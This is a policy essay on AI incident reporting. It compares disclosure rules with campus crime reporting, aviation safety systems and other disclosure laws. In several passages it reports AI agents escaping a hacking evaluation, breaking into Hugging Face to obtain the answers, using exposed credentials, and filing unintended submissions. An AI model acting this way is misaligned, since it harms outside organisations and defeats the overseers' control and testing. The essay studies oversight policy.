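Security researchers deal with this through **coordinated disclosure**. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it a set time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

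OpenAI's handling of Artifactory followed this pattern. It reported one flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, on 6 July, the day after it found the compromised system. Its public statement on 21 July mentioned a flaw in third-party software without naming the product, and its update on 28 July named Artifactory. For a week, readers could learn from OpenAI that agents had escaped through a software flaw, but not which product to examine.

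In ordinary coordinated disclosure, an independent researcher can press a slow company to act by threatening to publish. An AI developer often finds the fault in its own system, so nobody outside the company is tracking how long it takes to respond. For AI incidents, a regulator would have to do that.

A software maker can usually fix a flaw within weeks, whereas an AI model's tendency, such as persistence, may have no complete fix. If developers could wait for one, they might never warn anyone. Any delay should therefore have a fixed limit and apply only to the technical details.

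### A trigger for AI warnings

A rule on these lines could read:

> A developer must issue a warning if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system it built or operates has attacked an outside system, made an unauthorised submission to one or begun to cause serious harm, and that the danger continues. Within 24 hours of having those grounds, it must tell everyone it can identify as being at risk what happened and what they should do. If it cannot reach them directly, it must publish the warning. Until a fix is available, and for no more than 90 days, it may withhold details that would help an attacker, but it may not delay the warning itself.

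A stolen password would count as a continuing danger until its owner replaced it, and a false submission would count until the recipient discarded it. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face would have met the 24-hour deadline. For each of the four other accounts, a separate 24-hour period would have started when OpenAI identified the account. Anthropic's notice to the Philadelphia police about the false tip would have been eight days late.

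The rule might have mattered most in May. On 26 May, in an unrelated run, OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access around that time, but it is unclear whether the team knew about the credentials. If it did, the rule would have given Hugging Face more than six weeks' notice that OpenAI's agents were using its customers' accounts.

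"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than certainty, in line with Duncan's ruling, so some warnings will be wrong. The recipient of a mistaken private warning may spend a few hours checking its logs, but the developer could lose customers if the warning is public. That is a good reason to make direct notice the normal method, and to require a developer that issues a mistaken warning to send a correction to the same people.

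## What the register shows and what stays confidential

Warnings go mainly to people in danger. Everyone else has to rely on the three records published under the Clery Act: the annual security report, the daily crime log and a federal database.

The annual report divides its three years of figures by offence and place. In October 2026, a college's robbery figures might look like this (the numbers are invented):

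| Robberies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On campus | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| In student housing (included above) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off-campus college property | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Public property in or beside the campus | 3 | 5 | 2 |

A reader of the annual figures can see that most of the 2024 robberies happened on public property, but not when or on which street. The daily log gives those details, along with the outcome of the complaint if the college knows it. A parent can look up one college or compare several in the Department of Education's online database, which holds every college's annual figures but not the daily logs.

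In its *Supplemental Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Campus Crime Reporting Requirements* (2026), America First Legal, a conservative legal group, asks the Department of Education for a standard electronic form for campus crime logs and a public database that users could search by college, location, type of incident and period. At present each college keeps its own log, on campus or online, and formats vary widely, so colleges can be hard to compare even when they comply fully. The petition is part of a campaign to make colleges report violence at protests, but its complaint about the logs is valid whatever one thinks of that aim. An AI register could avoid the problem by requiring one electronic form from the start.

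### What the public can see of an AI report

According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, California's reporting form has four fields: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A college's crime log contains roughly as much detail. But the public cannot read the California reports, because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request state documents.

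Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information". The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

New York and Illinois use the same four fields and a similar exemption, as New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set out. The main differences are in what else the public gets:

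| Law | Individual reports | What the public can expect | First summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Exempt from records requests | Anonymised annual summary | 2027 |
| New York | Exempt from records requests | Anonymised annual summary; list of large developers | 2028 |
| Illinois | Exempt from records requests | Anonymised annual summary; list of large developers; redacted audit reports | By 1 January 2029 |
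| EU AI Act | Confidentiality rules apply | Warnings, if authorities issue them | Article 73 requires none |

The state summaries go to governors and legislators. Reports to a legislature usually become public, but none of the three laws requires the agency to publish the summary on its website.

California's first summary could report no incidents for 2026, because officials there judged the Hugging Face breach to be below the threshold.

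Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, which must immediately notify the European Commission. The article does not provide for a public register. *Article 78* requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, security interests and legal proceedings, but leaves them free to issue warnings. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it.

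Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 as lopsided because a regulator has to meet a high standard to get information, while a company can invoke trade secrecy with little evidence. The deletion rule also makes it harder to compare incidents over several years, so a register would need to keep at least a short entry for each incident permanently, even if the authority deleted the logs behind it.

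The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Databases built from the news

For now, the only available lists of AI incidents are unofficial. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. Members of the public submit news reports, and editors review them and group those about the same event. The database held 547 incidents by September 2023 (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*) and 1,200 by October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). A similar collection, AIAAIC, also relies on news reports but classifies harm differently, which makes the two hard to combine. The OECD's monitor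 searches the web for news of incidents and sorts what it finds.

Unlike the state summaries, these databases can name companies. But they omit any incident that journalists miss. Anthropic's model filed its first unintended visa application in May 2026, and a database that depended on the news could not have included the incident until the company disclosed it in October.

The rise from 547 incidents to 1,200 also does not show that AI became more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues point out that a count can rise because each use of AI has become riskier, people use AI more, or the press pays more attention.

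Abraham and colleagues tested the database on self-driving vehicles because California requires companies that test these vehicles to report collisions. The database had 75 such incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in more than half of the months. The average reporting delay was 170 days. They concluded that statistical corrections to the counts were not good enough to determine risk. Instead, they propose that a panel of experts use the data to judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established.

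Readers may still take a database's statements as firmer than they are. In 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about industrial-scale fraud and attributed the claim to a study.

Wei and Heim add that these databases often lack the technical information engineers need to prevent similar incidents. Government reports could supply that information and cover incidents that never reached the press. By 2029, though, a reader in Illinois may have an official total that doesn't include names, and no way to tell how much is missing from the unofficial list that does.

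### Anonymity among five companies

An anonymous total of incidents protects a company only if readers cannot work out which ones are its own. There are roughly five frontier developers. New York and Illinois will both publish lists of the large ones, and New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) requires New York's list.

Suppose a summary reports four incidents across five developers, and newspapers have already named the companies behind three of them. Readers can immediately match those three incidents to their developers, but the fourth could belong to any of the five.

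A developer that knows it was not responsible has only four other developers to suspect. It also has a reason to deny responsibility publicly, because customers may otherwise suspect it. If four of the five developers truthfully deny responsibility, everyone can identify the fifth. Some may stay silent on legal advice, which leaves innocent developers under suspicion too. Any detail in the summary, such as the month or whether the model was in internal use, makes guessing easier.

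Statistical agencies often withhold small counts. Some American health statistics, for instance, leave out counts below ten so that nobody can identify a patient. A summary of AI incidents that followed this rule would probably omit every count.

### How aviation learns without names

Anonymity works much better when thousands of people file reports. A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude can report it to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator. NASA's staff read the report, may call the pilot with questions, and remove names and other identifying details before adding it to a database that anyone can search.

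According to Wei and Heim, pilots trust the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) partly because NASA, which runs it, does not regulate airlines. The regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. ASRS received more than 2 million reports between 1975 and 2023, or roughly 40,000 a year.

With that many reports, patterns appear even without names. If 20 pilots from a dozen airlines describe the same confusing taxiway, the airport can repaint it without knowing who they were.

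The EU's Regulation 376/2014 combines confidentiality with a duty to report. Pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and certain others must report listed safety events within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority. Authorities keep personal details out of their databases and share the reports through a European repository, so an investigator in Portugal can look for similar events in Finland. The public gets an annual safety review with aggregated, anonymised information about the events. The regulation also limits when reports can be used to assign blame, with exceptions for serious misconduct.

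AI developers could learn from one another's reports in the same way, but the source would be much harder to disguise. An account of several hundred agents escaping from a cybersecurity test would narrow the source to very few companies, and the tools it described might reveal which one.

The ASRS model has not always worked elsewhere. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since developers compete intensely and already share little about their models.

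Aviation keeps reports of near misses anonymous, but the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes reports that name the airline. The closest equivalent for AI would be to keep accounts of near misses confidential and name the company when an incident has harmed someone outside it.

### What companies could reasonably keep secret

An engineer is more likely to write "we ignored the alert because it had been wrong twice that week" in a confidential report to the authority than in a public one, where the company's lawyers would probably remove it. That sentence could be the most useful one in the report, because other developers may have alerts that their staff ignore.

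Full reports on AI agents can also contain a lot of sensitive material. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what to record when someone compromises an agent. Their list includes the agent's memory, its permissions, the tools it used and its messages to other agents. Such records could reveal trade secrets, customers' personal data and weaknesses that an attacker could use. The experts also worried about attacks on the reporting system. An authority that stored complete reports from every frontier developer would be an obvious target, so it may be safer to leave the largest logs with the developer and require it to preserve them.

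Companies also worry about lawsuits. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a plaintiff could still quote a published report.

These are good reasons to withhold logs, software flaws and candid explanations, but much weaker reasons to withhold the company's name and the number of its incidents. Knowing that a developer had three incidents last year wouldn't help anyone copy a model or break into a server. The developer might lose customers because of the figure, but a college with high crime figures runs the same risk.

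### What names make possible

The most direct use of incident records that name companies is to help customers choose between them. A hospital that plans to give an agent access to its appointment system would want to know whether one supplier's agents had repeatedly broken into outside systems. It would also need usage figures and some evidence of each company's detection rate. Otherwise, it might choose a supplier that reported fewer incidents only because its agents were used less or because it searched less thoroughly for them.

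Outside researchers also need the register to name developers. Yung's study of campus audits was possible only because each university's figures were public. If one AI developer reported no incidents for three years while its four rivals reported a dozen each, a researcher who could see that would at least know where to start asking questions.

Figures published under a company's name also let people check its public statements. If an executive says that agents have never escaped from the company's tests, a journalist can check the claim against the register. An organisation affected by an incident can check whether the company reported it.

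Comparisons between AI companies can be unfair, as the ranking of dangerous colleges in 2000 may have been, but people will make them anyway. Without official figures, they will compare companies by how often each appears in the news. This can penalise a company that discloses its own failures, as Anthropic did in July and October 2026.

### Confidential detail and named counts

A law could give both sides most of what they want by setting two levels of disclosure. The developer would send the authority a confidential report within 72 hours, and further details as it learned them. Once a year, the public would get the number of incidents at each named developer over the past three years, broken down by category and stage of development.

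The register should publish a short named entry for each incident within 30 days of the first report, and use yearly counts for comparison. With yearly counts alone, an incident from January 2027 would not appear until 2028, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. Readers who saw only a count of three attacks also could not tell how serious the attacks were or whether they had the same cause.

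Another weakness of the arrangement is that the authority reading the candid account can also fine the company. Penalty relief would help, but Wei and Heim suggest that a government with two goals may need two systems. Engineers could report near misses to a body with no power to punish developers, as pilots report to NASA. The body would remove names and send the lessons privately to every developer. Rivals might guess which developer had the near miss, but customers would not read about it.

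The three states could do this without repealing their exemptions. They could require each developer to publish its register entries and annual counts on its website, as a college publishes its annual security report, and to send the state a copy in a standard electronic form. Illinois already requires this kind of publication for audits. A large developer must publish its auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it and, where possible, describe what kind of information it redacted and why. The same rule would suit incident entries, because readers would at least know that something was missing.

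### A sample entry

An entry for the breach of Hugging Face might look like the one below. The incident number is invented, and the last column shows what access the public would have had in the summer of 2026. Technical details marked "Delayed" would appear once a fix was available, or after 90 days at the latest.

| Field | Entry | Public access |
|---|---|---|
| Incident number | 2026-031 | Yes |
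| Developer | OpenAI | Yes |
| Category | Attack on an outside system | Yes |
| Stage | Evaluation | Yes |
| Dates of the break-in | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Yes |
| Date the developer linked it to its own agents | 20 July 2026 | Yes |
| Who noticed first | The affected organisation | Yes |
| Description | Agents escaped from a test and broke into a company to get the answers | Yes |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and one unreleased model | Yes |
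| Abilities of the unreleased model | Results of internal tests | Withheld |
| Affected organisation | Hugging Face | Withheld unless it agrees |
| Other services affected | Accounts on four services | Number only |
| Route to the internet | Flaws in Artifactory | Delayed |
| Number of agents in the attack | About 700 | Delayed until confirmed |
| Earlier warning signs | Monitoring alert on 27 June; internal system compromised by 5 July | Delayed until the investigation ends |
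| Corrective action | Summary of the plan agreed with the authority | Delayed until agreed |
| Logs, credentials and staff names | Kept by the developer or the authority | Withheld |

Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so the register would have named it straight away. A smaller company might prefer to stay anonymous, and the entry would still be useful without its name.

OpenAI would probably have objected most to the field for earlier warning signs. It shows that staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in, which could help a plaintiff argue that the company was careless. But other developers could learn the most from this field, and without it readers could not tell whether a company had no warning or dismissed one. The authority should be able to delay publishing this field for up to six months while it checks the facts, but the developer should not be able to remove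 it.

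## Whether publication changes behaviour

Publishing incidents makes an organisation safer only if somebody acts on what it publishes. The Clery Act is supposed to work in four steps:

1. Applicants, parents and students read a college's crime figures.
2. They understand what the figures mean.
3. They choose another college, take more care or complain.
4. The college makes its campus safer.

Researchers have looked at every step, though mostly by asking people for their opinions.

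### Who reads the annual security report

*The Impact of the Clery Campus Crime Disclosure Act on Student Behavior* (Janosik and Gehring, 2003) surveyed students at 305 colleges, with 3,866 usable replies, a response rate of 42 per cent. *Parents' Views on the Clery Act and Campus Safety* (Janosik, 2004) asked 435 parents of first-year students at one large university similar questions.

| | Students | Parents |
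|---|---|---|
| Knew of the Act | 27% | 26% |
| Read the summary for applicants | 22% | 25% |
| Read the full annual security report | 22% | 15% |
| Said the summary influenced the choice of college | 8% | 6% |

New America's *Reporting Burden in Higher Education* (2013) reports that 10 per cent of students considered crime figures when choosing a college. That matches Janosik and Gehring's result for private colleges and for small ones, but not their overall figure.

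Both surveys are more than 20 years old and have gaps. Community college students made up 13 per cent of the student respondents, compared with 38 per cent of students at the colleges the Act covers. The parents were attending orientation at a university their children had already chosen, so the survey missed any family that had ruled out that university because of crime. Among parents with a crime victim in the immediate family, 11 per cent said the summary had influenced them, compared with 4 per cent of other parents.

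More recent evidence is anecdotal. AACRAO's *25 Years Later, Has Clery Made Campuses Safer?* (2015) reprints an article in which Barbara O'Connor, police chief at the University of Connecticut, says that when she asks campus groups whether they have read the report, "maybe one or two people" say yes. The report grew from 17 pages in 2010 to 153 pages in 2013.

Crime figures can affect a college's income even if few applicants consider them. Suppose a college expects 2,000 new students a year, each paying $20,000. If 8 per cent of them consider crime figures and a quarter of that group go elsewhere after a bad report, the college would lose 40 students and $800,000 in first-year fees. The prospect of that loss gives administrators a reason to prevent crime, but it gives them just as much reason to underreport it.

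### What readers make of the figures

Connecticut reported 8 sexual assaults on campus in 2011, 13 in 2012 and 18 in 2013. Diane Moyer, a former legal director of the Pennsylvania Coalition Against Rape, urged parents to choose the colleges with the highest numbers, because those colleges were probably the most aware of the problem. Many parents would instead take an increase like Connecticut's as a warning.

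The figures also leave out almost everything about an incident. In 2012 a masked man pointed a gun at a Connecticut student and ordered her into his truck. She escaped, and the annual report listed the attack as a forcible sex offence, with no explanation.

The campus alert about the same attack was far more useful. Police spent nearly an hour interviewing witnesses and checking camera footage, then sent out a description of the man and his truck. A university employee recognised the truck, and police arrested the driver within hours. O'Connor thinks police would have caught him eventually, but credits the Clery Act's notification rules with speeding up the arrest.

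Students seem to respond better to this kind of short, current information. In Janosik and Gehring's survey, 60 per cent had read flyers, news articles or other material about campus crime. About 41 per cent (52 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men) said that such material or crime prevention programmes had changed how they protected themselves. Students reported these changes themselves, and nobody checked what they did. About half also said the information made them more likely to report a crime, so publicising crime well could raise a college's reported crime figures while making its students safer.

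### How colleges respond

Campus officials tend to think the Act improved crime reporting more than it reduced crime. Gregory and Janosik received replies from 371 senior campus police and security officials for a study published in 2003. Of these, 57 per cent said the Act had improved their crime-reporting procedures, and 43 per cent said it had led to better policies. Only 10 per cent credited it with reducing crime, and 90 per cent thought the annual reports had not changed students' behaviour.

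Student discipline officials were even less impressed. Gregory and Janosik (2003), in *The effect of the Clery Act on campus judicial practices*, surveyed members of the officials' professional association and received 422 replies. According to Douglas (2019), in *Efficacy of Clery Act Timely Warning and Emergency Notification Messages*, only 2 per cent of discipline officials thought the Act had reduced crime.

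These officials may have had their own reasons to dislike the law, since complying takes time and money. Connecticut was spending $400,000 a year on compliance by 2015. Campus Safety Magazine's *Clery Compliance Efforts at Many Colleges Need More Financial Support* (2024) describes a survey of more than 800 campus staff in which only 42.6 per cent thought their college spent enough on it. But officials who wanted to defend their own record would have had a reason to say that crime had fallen, and few credited the Act with reducing crime.

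*Making Campuses Safer for Students* (Fisher, Hartman and colleagues, 2002) describes the Act as a symbolic reform that made Congress and colleges take campus safety seriously but had not been shown to solve the problem.

### Why crime trends don't settle it

Colleges reported 66,221 of the main Clery Act crimes in 2005 and 37,389 in 2016, according to Douglas. The Act may have contributed to this fall of about 44 per cent, but crime also fell across the United States. Because the Act applied to nearly every college at once, there was no similar group of colleges without it for comparison.

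No one can compare crime before and after the Act because, as New America points out, there were no reliable figures before it. The incomplete data for earlier years suggest that violent crime on campuses was already falling between 1974 and 1992, while the national rate rose.

The law also affects what colleges record. Reported hate crimes rose from 60 in 2008 to 947 in 2009, just after Congress expanded the list of hate crimes that colleges had to count. Reports in the categories added in 2013, such as stalking, rose from 12,232 in 2014 to 16,201 in 2016. The second increase could reflect more offences or better recording by colleges.

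Confidential surveys of students avoid some of these problems. Linder and colleagues cite research that found rates of sexual violence on campuses have not declined since the Act. But surveys from different decades define sexual violence differently, and the rates might have risen without the Act. On this evidence, the Act has probably improved how colleges record crimes and warn people, but its effect on crime is unknown.

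### Disclosure laws with better evidence

Economists have measured some other disclosure laws more precisely, because those laws applied to some organisations or places and not to others.

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations of safety standards. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger systems had to mail the report directly to customers, and this requirement reduced their violations by 30 to 44 per cent and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Most households can't change their water supplier, so the pressure presumably came from complaints, local politics or managers' embarrassment.

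Some of that improvement may not have been real. In 2009 Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead found that some Massachusetts water systems were taking extra samples to avoid violating a rule on bacteria. A system with 3 contaminated samples out of 50 would exceed a 5 per cent limit, but 10 more clean samples would bring it within the limit. An AI developer could similarly reduce its incident rate by running millions of trivial tasks.

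Mining provides a cleaner test. In 2010 Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines that the rule covered with mines that it did not. The rule reduced safety citations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent.

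The main reason for doubt is that an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners a few months before the law passed. Even without the law, the explosion might have made large mining companies more careful or led inspectors to watch them more closely. Christensen and colleagues tested both explanations and concluded that the wider circulation of the records explained the evidence better.

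For years the most famous success of publication was the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the apparent effect of restaurant grades on hospital admissions for food poisoning disappeared with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the grades began, so admissions there would have fallen afterwards anyway. They fell similarly in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

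Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, and found that surgeons and hospitals had shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients and that sicker patients had worse outcomes as a result. In a Pennsylvania survey that Schneider and Epstein published in 1996, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

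Peterson and colleagues (1998) reached a more favourable view. They found that the death rate after bypass surgery among elderly New Yorkers fell by 33 per cent between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationally, and that no more of them were leaving the state for surgery than before. But death rates after surgery leave out patients who never had the operation. Dranove and colleagues tried to include those patients by following everyone admitted with a heart attack, so their warning is hard to dismiss.

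A developer could behave like those surgeons. The breach of Hugging Face began with a test of hacking ability, and the simplest way to avoid such an incident is to stop testing for hacking. A register should therefore show how much dangerous-capability testing each developer does, so that readers do not mistake a low incident count from a company that barely tests for a good record.

### When disclosure works

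Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared disclosure policies in fields from finance to food. They concluded that disclosure works when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when the disclosing organisations notice those decisions and respond. One of their leading examples was the Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grade, which diners see at the door as they choose where to eat.

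The later findings weaken that example, but the mining study supports the general idea. The safety records had been public all along, but companies improved only after Congress put the records in documents that investors already read. A college's annual security report, by contrast, is a long document that few applicants would think to look for.

Readers also need a personal reason to act. An applicant who reads about burglaries on a campus has one, because they could be the next victim. But many AI incidents harm people who are not the developer's customers. A bank buying an agent to process invoices may not care that the supplier's test agents broke into another company, as long as its own agent works well. Customers will therefore put the least pressure on developers over harm to outsiders, which is much of what the public has to fear from AI.

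### Who would act on an AI register

Business customers are the most likely to read the register regularly. Large companies often check a supplier's security before they buy, and could add the register to those checks. They could also refer to it in contracts, for example by reserving the right to cancel if a supplier hides an incident. But there are only about five frontier developers, and a buyer who finds incidents at all of them may choose the cheapest. The register would still help that buyer decide which permissions to give an agent.

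Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay for some of the damage. A company that insures a hospital against AI failures could charge more to cover an agent with a bad record, or require a person to approve the agent's payments. A few dozen incidents a year would be enough to show insurers which precautions to require, but too few to calculate accurate premiums, and of little help in estimating the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened.

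Investors could influence developers without ever looking at the register if its entries also appeared in financial filings. The mining rule suggests that regulators should require developers with publicly traded shares to include them. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public makes this a practical possibility. But investors care about incidents mainly when they threaten profits, so the requirement would work best alongside substantial fines or liability for damage.

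Researchers and journalists can read the figures on everyone else's behalf, as Yung did in his study of campus audits.

A state government has already responded to AI incidents without a register. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that alarm over rogue AI led California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to order new safety rules in September. The order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order came about two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins, which is much faster than customers usually change suppliers.

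### Learning from other companies' failures

All of these readers put pressure on the company that had the incident. Even if no customers read it, a register can also help other developers find the same fault in their own systems. For example, Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models because OpenAI had disclosed one.

Suppose five developers have the same fault, and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it within a year. There is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them will notice, and if that company tells the others, all five can fix it. This calculation assumes that each developer's chance is independent, which is optimistic because they use similar monitoring methods, but sharing would still help a great deal.

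Colleges learn less from one another's crime figures, because a count of burglaries doesn't show how the burglars got in, and most colleges already know about propped-open doors. AI developers face failures nobody has seen before, so a good explanation of one incident may be more useful to them than a year of statistics.

The state laws don't ensure that anyone will produce that explanation. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A report that an agent "gained unauthorised access" would alert other developers, but they wouldn't learn from it which safeguard had failed.

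This benefit does not depend on the public, so an AI register could be worth having even if it had as few readers as a college's annual security report, as long as the technical accounts reached other developers.

### The limits of disclosure

An annual count is of little use against a rare catastrophe. A developer with a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year has about a 90 per cent chance of recording none in ten years. Reports of near misses might reveal the danger, but only if the catastrophe resembled an earlier near miss.

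Disclosure also can't force a company to fix a fault it knows about. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system. It resumed its hacking tests two days later, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. If a law had required a report of the takeover within 72 hours, officials would have had it by 8 July, three days before the break-in. If the law required only disclosure, they could have published the report but could not have stopped the tests.

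They might have prevented the breach if they'd had the power to order a halt, but they would have had to recognise within three days a danger that OpenAI's own leaders had underestimated.

### California's proposals

The recommendations that California released on 18 November 2026 go well beyond disclosure. Besides independent testing and wider incident reporting, they propose three new powers for the state, according to the Governor of California:

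- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving each company to set its own.
- It could order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models.
- It could cap **recursive self-improvement**, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These are only proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Even if the legislature adopts all of them, a shutdown order could do little about copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

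The proposals would address a weakness critics saw in California's law from the start. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Independent testing would give the state its own evidence.

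### Reporting as evidence for stricter rules

Supporters of the existing law reply that governments need evidence before they can write good standards. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. California's law is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that the government can check and use in later rules.

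This was part of the plan before the law passed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended principles based on "trust but verify". In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) described the result as "evidence-generating transparency". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents the law as a way to prepare for future regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology.

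The Hugging Face breach supports this argument. A standard written in 2025 might have required developers to test dangerous agents without internet access. OpenAI's test would have met that standard, but the agents still escaped. Regulators who have studied the incident can write a better rule, such as one requiring developers to stop a test when agents take over an internal system.

But so far the law has produced little of this evidence, since even the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported under it. The argument therefore supports a much broader reporting duty than California now has. The Carnegie report says the current law should not be "the final chapter" and that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

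The argument also doesn't justify waiting for evidence of a catastrophe before creating emergency powers. A government can learn from a series of break-ins which technical standards to set, but it needs the authority to stop a dangerous system before the first disaster, even if it never uses that authority.

Shutdown powers could, however, make companies less willing to report. In the earlier example, reporting cost a company $50 million and a discovered cover-up cost it $151 million, so reporting was cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was above about 33 per cent. If both reporting and a discovered cover-up also led to a shutdown costing $100 million, that threshold would rise to about 60 per cent.

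The law could avoid this by making shutdowns shorter for companies that report promptly. Their shutdowns would last only until they had contained the danger, while a company that hid an incident would stay shut until a full independent investigation was complete. If the short shutdown cost $20 million and the long one $100 million, reporting would make financial sense once the chance of discovery reached 28 per cent, a slightly lower threshold than with no shutdown power.
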